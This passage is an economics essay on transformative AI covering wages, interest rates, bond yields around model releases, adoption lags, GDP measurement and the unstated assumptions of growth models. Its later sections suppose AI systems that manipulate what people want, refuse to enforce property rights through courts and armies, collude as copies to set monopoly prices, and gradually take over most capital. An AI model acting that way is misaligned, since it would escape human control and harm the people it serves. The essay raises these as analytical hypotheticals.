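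Individual wages could change much more abruptly than the average wage. In Restrepo's model, wages change gradually if computing power is scarce, because firms automate each task only when they can afford the computing. If computing is plentiful but firms lack the algorithms, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. Workers who can do several kinds of work then move to another. When AI takes over the last kind of work they can do, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing that replaces them. Until then, they may earn unusually high wages, so their current pay would be a poor guide to their future pay.

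### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common argument that human wages will hold up is based on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI worker can write 20 reports or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or teach two lessons. If AI workers are scarce, they should write reports and leave the lessons to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of this argument.

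The argument changes once companies can copy AI workers. As copies multiply, reports become plentiful and the price of a lesson rises to two reports. At that price an AI worker earns as much by teaching as by writing, so additional copies can teach too, which keeps the price from rising further. The person now earns four reports an hour, compared with the one she could write herself. She will never earn more than that unless she gets better at teaching, however much the economy grows.

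Comparative advantage guarantees that a person has something worth selling, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an hour of AI work costs $10 and produces 20 reports, so each report costs 50 cents. A person who writes four reports an hour then earns $2 an hour. If the cost of an hour of AI work falls to 10 cents, her hourly wage falls to 2 cents. She can still afford four reports with an hour's pay, but she can't afford her apartment unless the rent also falls by 99%.

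Restrepo offers a stronger guarantee, that total wages must be at least as high with AI as without it. If some workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing as they did before, an efficient economy would already have arranged it. He notes that this argument works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, because workers in the zone would otherwise have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

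Workers would also need tools. Restrepo's model of the economy before AI has no machines, but real workers use trucks, buildings and computers that mostly belong to someone else. This is why he can guarantee that wages don't fall while Korinek and Suh predict a collapse. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, a person working without machines produces 0.50, which equals the wage after the collapse. Wages therefore don't fall below what people can produce without machines, as Restrepo's guarantee requires, but workers lose everything they gained from using other people's capital.

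### What savers require

The usual theory of interest rates starts with a saver who can spend a dollar now or lend it and spend more later. If she has planned well, both options are worth the same to her. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls by η% when her consumption rises by 1%. If her consumption grows at a rate g, an extra dollar loses value at the rate η·g. She may also be impatient and discount the future at a rate δ. The interest rate has to make up for both:

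r = δ + η · g

This is the saver's Euler equation, and r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The table sets δ at 1%.

| Expected growth of consumption | Real interest rate, η = 1 | Real interest rate, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

People who expect to be much richer see little reason to save, and many would like to borrow, so lenders can charge higher interest rates. A risk of extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 1% annual risk adds one percentage point to the interest rate, r.

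Interest rates should also be high because, if machines can build more machines quickly, no one will lend at a rate far below the return on a machine. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, capital earns 40% a year after depreciation. Growth of 18%, an η of 2 and a discount rate of 4% give the same figure, since 4 + 2 × 18 = 40. High rates during a boom are therefore a fairly robust prediction. Aging could offset part of the rise, because in Wabenga Yango's model longer lives make people save more, which pushes returns down.

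### Low rates as evidence about AI

If expected growth raises rates, bond prices might reveal when investors expect transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were too low for investors to expect it within that time, whether the AI would make people rich or kill them. They said this could mean either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. The academic version of their argument also compared countries and, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025) in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found higher real rates where growth, or expected growth, was higher. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

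Low rates rule out less than this argument suggests, because investors may be unsure. Suppose they consider two futures. In one, consumption grows by 2% a year for 30 years. In the other, it grows by 2% for 15 years and then by 20% for 15 years. With η at 1 and δ at 1%, the Euler equation gives these yields on a 30-year bond:

| Probability of the boom | Yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
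| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

An extra dollar is worth very little to investors during a boom, so the price of a long-term bond depends almost entirely on its value if no boom happens. A 10% chance of the largest economic boom in history therefore adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the yield. Low long-term rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom within 30 years, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at 1% or 10%.

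### Bond yields around AI releases

Changes in yields when news arrives could be more informative than their level. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The basic theory predicts that yields rise if AI progress makes investors expect faster growth or extinction.

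Other news also moves bond markets, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that declines as large as those within 15 trading days of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For a 30-day window, the figure was 13%. They then divided the releases by whether the median date for general AI predicted by users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later. Yields clearly fell around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

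Taken literally, the Euler equation implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the economy's normal growth rate. Investors are unlikely to have become that pessimistic while AI was improving so quickly.

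*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) gives another reason for caution. It adds open models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases but rose by about the same amount around open ones, and the overall effect was close to zero. Whether Metaculus forecasts had moved earlier or later made little difference in this sample. Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is difficult to explain the opposite reactions by beliefs about how fast AI is advancing. Investors may care about who will profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

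Falling yields could also be consistent with faster growth, because faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. According to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower US government bond yields by about 0.7 points if markets took it fully into account. With η at 2, the Euler equation predicts that the same news would raise yields by only 0.2 points, so the effect of safer debt could easily outweigh it. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

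Greater uncertainty could lower yields too, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If η is 2 and the typical annual surprise in consumption rises from 2% to 10%, the interest rate falls by about 1.9 points under the standard formula. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, uncertainty accounts for little of the decline. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI led to expensive treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to buy them, even if they expected to be richer.

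Investors might also be inattentive, as Chow and colleagues recognized. An investor who expects a boom in 20 years can bet against long-term bonds but may lose money for most of that time, and one who expects extinction could never collect on a bet. Bond yields moved around the time of the releases, which suggests that some investors were paying attention but doesn't show that they interpreted the news correctly.

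Inequality may be the most important objection, because the Euler equation applies to each saver's consumption, not to the economy's average. Suppose AI's owners expect to become much richer, while most workers expect their consumption to fall by 3% a year. If η is 1 and the discount rate δ is 1%, those workers would be willing to lend at −2%. If they or their pension funds hold most of the bonds, news of faster AI progress could lower interest rates even though everyone expects total output to grow faster. Predicting interest rates before a boom therefore requires predicting what wages workers expect to earn.

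## From AI capability to measured GDP

In most growth models, machines take over a task as soon as they can do it more cheaply than people, someone buys whatever they produce, and all of it counts as output. In a real economy, each of these steps takes time and can go wrong. This is why Moll and Imas expect an explosion in what AI can do but not in GDP. They suggest growth of 4 to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they aren't making a forecast. They argue that growth of 10% or more would require five conditions to hold at once:

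1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 17%. But the conditions overlap, and the last may not be necessary.

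Even Moll and Imas's baseline, which adds two or three percentage points to growth, is ambitious. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. The baseline falls between the modest and substantial scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, in which growth reaches 2.4% and 5.4% respectively.

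Moll has also bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. Measuring from the earlier peak excludes a rebound from a recession. Three other people made bets on the same terms, for total stakes of $240,000 against $60,000.

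At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20%. The bet tests only part of the argument, since Moll would still win after several years of 12% growth, even though that growth would refute Moll and Imas. The 20% figure also doesn't precisely measure what either side believes. Money is worth less to people during a boom, so anyone betting on a boom for personal gain should ask for better odds. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because his winnings would go to charity.

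### How long adoption takes

AI's effect on growth depends on how quickly firms adopt it. Suppose AI eventually raises output by half, while everything else in the economy keeps growing by 2% a year. Free cognitive work raises output by that much in the weak-links formula when σ is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. The table also shows a case in which AI doubles output.

| Years until adoption is complete | Annual growth if AI raises output by half | Annual growth if AI doubles output |
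|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.6% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 3.8% |

The same technology can therefore produce double-digit growth or a boost that economists might struggle to notice. In every row, growth returns to 2% once adoption is complete. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while it spread, then left productivity higher but growing no faster than before.

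Earlier technologies spread slowly. DeLong notes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that computers, like electricity before them, took decades to raise productivity. Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth surged only in the late 1990s.

Measured productivity can fall when firms first adopt AI. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls by 5% with no change in hours, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. If the redesign later lets all 100 employees produce 10% more, measured productivity rises by 16% from its low point. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph. The statistics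 understate progress while firms are building knowledge and new routines, then overstate it when those investments pay off.

Company accounts add to the measurement problem because they often record the cost of training models and refining data as a running expense instead of an investment (IMF 2026). According to the same IMF commentary, GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays, and understate its wider effects by missing the productivity gains that spread to other firms.

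In a survey of 6,000 executives summarized by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), about 70% of firms use AI. Executives report that it has had little effect on productivity in the past three years but expect it to double productivity growth over the next three. These answers fit the J-curve, but they would look the same if the executives were too optimistic. Almost any disappointing year is consistent with the early part of a J-curve, so supporting the theory requires separate evidence that firms are investing in reorganization. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what they achieved in those hours, they would get only about 4% more done.

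Software development illustrates how a large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain in what reaches customers. Suppose AI lets programmers write 180% more code in the same time, but coding makes up only 36% of the work behind a release. The rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it, goes no faster. The company can then release only 30% more software, and even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%.

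AI may speed up those jobs too, and as Coey points out, inventors have the most to gain from fixing bottlenecks. New companies can also organize themselves around AI from the start, with no old routines to replace. AI reached 70% of firms far faster than electricity spread through factories, though most firms still use it lightly. In Epoch AI's simulation, growth also becomes very fast long before automation covers the whole economy. But the simulation leaves out slow adoption, so it addresses the objection about breadth but not the one about speed.

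### Why cheap goods lose weight in GDP

Real GDP is a weighted average. To a close approximation,

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates growth in each period twice, once at the earlier period's prices and once at the later period's, then takes the geometric average of the two and chains these averages together. When a good's price collapses, its share of spending may shrink, and further increases in its quantity then add less to GDP.

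Suppose an economy produces only software and nursing care, and at first spends half its income on each. AI doubles software output every year, while the output of care stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, each doubling cuts the price of software relative to care by three-quarters.

| Year | Amount of software | Price relative to care | Software's share of spending | Growth of real GDP |
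|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 33% | 34% |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1/64 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 16 | 1/256 | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 1/1,024 | 3% | 4% |

Software production doubles in every year of the table, but GDP growth falls from 34% to 4%. After five years, chained GDP is about twice its starting level. Valuing the same quantities of software and care at the original prices would show a 16.5-fold rise in output, while using the final prices would show a rise of 3%.

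The slowdown is real, not a statistical error. Software gets cheap because people who already have plenty of it value one more program very little. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* uses the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. Nobody uses 40,000 times as much light, because a room needs only a limited amount.

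Similarly, as computing's share of American business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%, a given improvement in computing added less to growth. If the quantity of computing grows by 30% a year, it adds 1.3 percentage points to growth at the old share but only 0.9 at the new one. Jones summarizes the trend in a slide as "rapid price declines dominate". A commentary quoted in *On not feeling the AGI* applies the same logic to farming, which shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent as food became cheap.

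This result also depends on σ. If σ between software and care were 2, total spending on software would rise as its price fell. Software's share of spending would reach 85% by the fifth year, and real GDP would grow by 77% that year. Cheap AI could create products that people want much more of, as cheap computing did in the late 1990s, when computers' share of income rose. If AI could also provide care, the problem would disappear, because spending would have no slow-growing sector to move into. Moll and Imas's second condition is therefore hardest to meet when automation is partial. With full automation, it fails only if customers insist on human workers or if land, energy or other physical inputs run short.

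### Who buys the output

Automation also takes income from workers, who do most of the buying. Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners, each of whom wants no more than ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to picking coconuts and output rises. Once machines do both jobs, the workers have no income to spend, and the owners still want only 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

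The general version needs one equation. Let m be the part of each extra dollar of income that people spend, on average, and let b be the spending that doesn't depend on income. If firms produce only what people buy and nobody invests, output is

Y = b + m · Y, so Y = b/(1 − m)

In Imas's example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With labor's share of income at 60%, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If b is 38, output is b/(1 − m), or 100. If AI then cuts labor's share to 5%, m falls to 0.235. If cheaper goods raise b only to 40, output falls to 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

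The result is very sensitive to b, which measures how much more people want when goods get cheaper.

| b after AI | Output falls if labor's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | Never falls |

For instance, labor's share falls from 60% to 45% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. By this formula, b would have to rise by 28% to keep output from shrinking.

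The formula leaves out investment, so whatever the owners save disappears. In reality, more saving would push interest rates down until firms borrowed the money to invest. Imas adds this step and finds that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that to happen, output drops to about 37.

That outcome requires machines that can replace almost everyone but are too unprofitable to build. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, by contrast, capital earns 40% a year, so owners would invest even at interest rates well above zero. The two models differ on whether anyone will eventually want what the machines produce. Imas himself expects weak demand to slow growth, but says growth will "probably not" turn negative, because people have kept finding new things to want, labor's share would have to fall very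 far, and governments would probably step in first.

He also describes a slower route to decline, based on a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In the model, automation lowers wages, so people save less and the capital stock shrinks. This benefits the generation that already owns capital but leaves later generations worse off.

A milder demand problem could arise without any fall in output. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation raises investment's share of output, which shrinks the consumer market that rewards innovation. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* explains that firms that foresee the smaller market may decide not to automate the next task, so productivity stalls even though the technology to raise it exists. Suppose automating a task costs $70 million and earns 1% of the consumer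 market. If that market is worth $8 billion, the project earns $80 million and a firm goes ahead. If the market shrinks to $5 billion, the project would earn $50 million, so no firm undertakes it.

The firm cares about the size of the consumer market, not its share of output. If output doubles while consumption's share falls from 80% to 50%, the consumer market still grows by a quarter. Firms can also sell AI to other firms that are investing. Demand is therefore most likely to hold growth back if automation shifts income to owners before it raises output much.

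*AI and the global economy* (2026), a BIS bulletin, describes an investment surge that firms increasingly finance with debt, while the productivity payoff remains uncertain. How much people save also matters in models that leave out weak demand. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the response of saving accounts for the difference between 11.7% and 2.2% annual growth.

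### Cyber incidents and research

Cyber incidents could interrupt a boom, because an attack on one essential system can stop everything that depends on it. To cut a year's growth from 10% to 5%, incidents would have to reduce that year's output by about 4.5%, equivalent to shutting down the whole economy for more than two weeks. The same damage every year would lower the level of output but not its later growth. Damage would have to increase faster than output to keep growth down permanently, and AI can help defenders as well as attackers. The indirect effect may be larger, since firms that fear attacks may give AI systems less access and adopt them more slowly.

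GDP is also a poor measure of this kind of harm. It doesn't subtract the value of destroyed capital, and it counts the money firms spend on repairs. A ransom payment transfers money from one owner to another, so by itself it doesn't change GDP.

Moll and Imas's last condition, explosive technological progress, is needed if automation remains partial, because the gains from automating a limited set of tasks run out. It isn't strictly needed under full automation, because machines that build more machines can keep the economy growing fast without new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think disappointing research results are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But fully automating physical work within Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years would probably require a lot of research.

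### What real GDP misses

GDP can also miss benefits that do reach people. Suppose a patient would pay $10,000 for a drug that doesn't exist yet. A company introduces it at $100, and she pays for it by spending $100 less at restaurants. Her total spending and all existing prices stay the same, so real GDP barely changes, although she is about $9,900 better off. Statisticians have no earlier price for the drug, so they can't record its arrival as a fall in price.

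Philip Trammell argues on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* that "real GDP is not a quantity". He imagines people whose only good is horses, which they ride and use for milk and skins. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would let them live as well as a middle-class American. Yet any index that doubles when all quantities double must rise without limit as the number of horses grows, so it would eventually rank the horse economy above modern America's.

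A forecast that GDP will rise a hundredfold is therefore ambiguous. People might have far more of today's goods and soon tire of them, or they might have treatments and experiences that no amount of today's goods could replace. The second future could be much better even if measured growth were slower.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu thought past errors in measured growth were too small to hide an explosion. That is a reasonable reading of history, but AI may produce a different mix of new goods, free services and familiar products. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports Nobel laureate Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. MacAskill's bet settles on the official figures, so he could lose it even if Spence is right.

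### Which number a forecast describes

Many growth models have only one good, so physical output and real GDP are the same thing. In an economy with several goods, they can grow at very different rates. Take the case in which machines build machines without human labor, but consumer industries still need people. If capital goods grow by 30% a year, consumption by 10%, and investment makes up a fifth of spending, then

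growth of real GDP = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

A forecaster who predicted explosive growth would be right about AI capability but would overestimate GDP growth. Moll could therefore still win his bet with MacAskill over double-digit growth, even though he would have lost the underlying argument. Most people's living standards would depend on the 10% and on who received it.

Calculations of how fast factories can copy themselves, and how soon they would use up the Earth's land and energy, are about physical output. GDP could keep growing after physical output reached those limits if people valued better products that needed no more energy. The weak-links results are about the value of output, so a forecast of a million times more software and a forecast that this software will raise GDP by only 2% can both be correct.

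Interest rates depend on how much savers value an extra dollar. If AI brings them new goods they badly want, that value may fall only a little as they get richer, and rates need not rise as much as the Euler equation predicts from GDP growth.

The labor share avoids many of these problems because it is a ratio of two amounts of money in the same year, so calculating it doesn't require comparing prices over time. Forecasts of real wages do require such comparisons. If a worker's pay buys ten times as much software but half as much housing, the choice of price index may determine whether her measured real wage rises or falls.

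## Assumptions about owners, consumers and institutions

To calculate the labor share, economists have to decide which income goes to workers and which goes to owners. They already disagree about how to divide the earnings of self-employed people, and the problem would get harder if AI systems earned, owned and spent money themselves. Growth models normally assume that people own all the capital and do all the consuming, and that courts will keep enforcing property rights. Economists seldom state these assumptions, because they hold well enough in the economies the data come from.

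Jan Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, argues that this habit makes most economic modeling of a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) irrelevant or misleading. He thinks the mathematics is usually right. But a model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the hard part is deciding what to keep.

### What growth models take for granted

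In standard models, output and profits matter because people consume the output and human owners spend the profits. An AI system that owned property and had its own goals wouldn't fit these models. If it bought computing power to pursue those goals, economists should probably count the purchase as consumption. Total output could then grow as fast as the model predicts, but output per person would no longer measure how well people live.

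Models also take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents, who can often change what she wants just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes how a system can then become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, so people's choices stop being good evidence of what benefits them. AI could have this effect just by being persuasive, even if it owned nothing.

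Persuasion could also change growth by changing how much owners save. In the economy where each machine can build one more machine a year and 5% of machines wear out annually, growth is 15% if owners save 20% of output. If AI advertising led them to save only 10%, growth would be 5%. Growth would exceed today's 2% as long as owners saved more than 7%.

Changing tastes also make measured growth less reliable. On Epoch AI's podcast, Trammell explains that real GDP growth between two dates can depend on the order of events in between, unless everyone has the same stable tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good at every level of wealth. Suppose an economy produces two goods, A and B, and the output of each eventually doubles. People first spend 90% of their income on A, then switch to spending 90% on B. The economy starts and ends with the same outputs and tastes whatever the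 order, but chained GDP rises about 3.5-fold if each good's output doubles while that good is popular, and only about 15% if it doubles while the other good is popular.

Property rights depend on institutions that growth models leave out. Owning shares usually means that a company or government records the ownership in a database, and that police and courts will enforce it. AI systems that ran the courts and the army could refuse to enforce it. This possibility most threatens the prediction that today's owners will keep their returns. If owners face a 1% chance of losing everything each year, they have a 37% chance of keeping their property for a century. At 5% a year, the chance is 0.6%.

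Market models also assume that buyers and sellers are separate, but AI systems can copy themselves, merge or run as thousands of instances. If a thousand shops let copies of one AI set their prices, an economist might count a thousand competitors and expect prices close to cost, but the copies might price like a monopolist. If prices were 50% above cost, workers who receive two-thirds of costs would receive 44% of income, even without any automation.

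How work is divided among minds also affects productivity. Trammell notes that some lawyers and bankers earn more than twice as much for an 80-hour week as they would for 40 hours. He infers that work is more productive when one mind holds the whole project. An AI system with a much larger memory than a person's could hold larger projects, and a model that counts AI workers as extra people would omit this gain.

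Growth models separate capital, which people own, from labor, which nobody can own. Kulveit points out that slave economies already blurred this distinction. AI blurs it again, because companies can make and own AI systems that learn and make decisions as workers do. Suppose human workers earn $5 of every $100 of income and AI workers bring in $60. If companies own the AI workers, the labor share is 5%. If the AI workers own themselves and statisticians count their pay as wages, it is 65%. The prediction that the labor share will fall is therefore about human labor.

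### Ten doubts multiplied

Kulveit uses a calculation to show how much these assumptions could matter. If an analysis ignores ten questions that could each reverse its result, and the usual answer to each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but many of them depend on whether people stay in control of AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people stay in control, and that each assumption has a 95% chance of holding if they do and a 25% chance if they don't. Each assumption still has a 60% chance of holding overall.

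| How the ten assumptions are related | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% |
| Linked through human control of AI | 30% |
| All true or all false together | 60% |

Dependence between assumptions can also lower the chance that they all hold. Kulveit's example is an economist who expects comparative advantage to protect wages but also assumes that companies can copy AI workers freely, which removes most of that protection. If two assumptions each have a 60% chance of holding but tend to exclude each other, the chance that both hold can be as low as 20%, compared with 36% if they are independent.

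Many conclusions need only a few of the assumptions. If a conclusion needs three, there is a 22% chance that all three are correct, even if they are independent. A false assumption also doesn't always reverse the result. If each false assumption did so only half the time, a conclusion that used all ten would have an 11% chance of holding. And a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails. The 0.6% figure is a good reason not to treat a long chain of assumptions as a forecast, but it isn't an estimate of how often economists' conclusions about AI are wrong.

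A commenter on the essay made the same objection, arguing that the predictions of faster growth and a falling human labor share don't depend on who consumes the output or whether AI influences what people want. This is mostly right. AI owners who reinvested everything would make the economy grow faster, and human workers' share is the same whether the rest of the income goes to people or to machines. Other predictions are less secure.

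| Prediction | If AI systems own capital and consume | If AI changes what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows faster | Holds | Holds unless people save very little |
| Human workers' share of income falls | Holds | Holds unless people come to insist on human services |
| People consume much more | May fail | Holds unless people save very little |
| People are better off | May fail | Hard to judge, because the standard has changed |
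| Today's owners get most of the gains | Fails if AI wealth grows faster | Fails if they can be talked out of their wealth |

Kulveit thinks an economist can reasonably either try to include every consideration that might reverse the result, such as government and military technology, or study one mechanism and clearly mark where the model stops applying. He objects when a study of one mechanism circulates as if it had tried to include all those considerations.

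### Who inherits the machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), which Kulveit uses as an example, is a good test of this complaint. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because returns fell and wages rose when the rich accumulated capital. Full automation would remove this correction, and a growing share of income would go to whoever owned the robots.

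Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well above 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the stock that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. The highest Gini coefficient recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

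Small differences in saving and returns would then compound. Suppose the richest 1% earn 30% a year and save 90% of it, so their wealth grows by 27%. Everyone else earns 25% and saves 60%, so their wealth grows by 15%. Starting from today's division of stock ownership, the richest 1% would own 90% after 20 years and 99.4% after 50. By then, everyone else with savings would be about a thousand times richer than at the start, but someone with only wages to live on could be destitute.

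In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that this follows from the essay's premises but says several of them are unstated. For the conclusion to hold, people have to survive, remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly in a world where AI is far more capable than they are. Governments also have to respect property on any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. Mowshowitz quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI could become so powerful and still obey property law as people understood it in 2025.

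The assumption that people remain the main owners is especially weak, because the essay contains an argument against it. Trammell and Patel conclude that the future belongs to those who start out rich, save patiently, take the right amount of risk and can commit to a plan. They also note that AI agents may find commitment much easier than people do. AI systems would fit the description well, except that they would start with almost nothing, which might only delay them. Starting with 0.1% of all capital, and with human wealth growing by 25% a year, they would own half of all capital after 176 years if their own wealth grew by 30% a year, after 90 years at 35% and after 38 years at 50%. Laws could forbid AI systems to own property, but the growth model can't predict whether governments would pass such laws or be able to enforce them.

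The essay's main remedy, a progressive tax on capital, also depends on government. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. If output per person grew a hundredfold, a tax of 1% of output could give everyone today's average income. But capital would move away from taxes faster. If returns are 5% a year, an investor who redirects new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to hold twice as much there. If returns are 100%, this takes no more than a year. The tax would therefore need cooperation from nearly every country.

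It would also need governments that still answer to voters. Trammell and Patel argue that people could keep political power after their labor lost its value, because power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production. Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state facing such threats would have a reason to want fewer people at large. His reply is convincing about violence as a safeguard, but it leaves open whether people could build AI officials and soldiers that reliably obeyed elected leaders, which would protect democracy better than threats could.

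Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model in a world of capital-driven growth and won't try to integrate every implication of AGI. Within those limits, they make a sound argument that one historical check on inequality would stop working. But in a summary for readers, Patel writes that full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling "all the galaxies". That forecast depends on all the premises that Mowshowitz lists.

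### Economists revise their own models

Some economists have begun to replace these assumptions. In his March 2026 lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh discussed eight assumptions that AI may force economists to revise. He called AI an "informational shock" as well as a productivity shock, because it weakens the signals that economists rely on: output as a sign of effort, degrees as a sign of skill, prices as a sign of scarcity and choices as a sign of what people want.

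Leigh's example for skill is a student who submits an excellent essay that AI wrote. In growth accounting, economists estimate workforce quality partly from years of schooling. If students used AI to earn the same degrees while learning less, the accounts would overstate the growth of labor and understate TFP.

He also questions whether economists can treat technology as a single number that raises all output equally, and cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the quality of one task multiplies the value of the others. Suppose a worker splits ten hours evenly between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. If output is the product of the two qualities, she produces 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, she can spend all ten hours on the other, and output doubles to 5 × 10 = 50. Her pay could therefore rise even though the machine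 does one of her two tasks.

Trammell gives an example on Epoch AI's podcast in which automating a task saves no time. Pamela Mishkin, then at OpenAI, had to email him and later discuss the email with him on a call. AI could have written the email faster, but she would have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. If much work is like this, task-based models predict gains too early. Once AI could do both the email and the call, the gains would arrive suddenly, and they might be larger than the models predict because one system could use what it learned from each task in all the others.

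Trammell calls economic theory "primarily a destructive project", meaning that it is most useful for showing that something people considered inevitable might not happen. These examples fit that description, because they show that a task's current cost is a poor guide to the gains from automating it but don't give a better estimate.

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, go further and replace the distinction between capital and labor. All production, they argue, requires physical action and instructions for it:

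Y = F(hardware, software)

Hardware here includes machines and human muscle, and software includes computer programs and human thought. When an excavator replaces people digging with shovels, one kind of hardware replaces another, which is called mechanization. When the excavator drives itself, digital software also replaces human thought, which is called automation. A standard model counts both excavators as capital, although only the self-driving one can work without a person.

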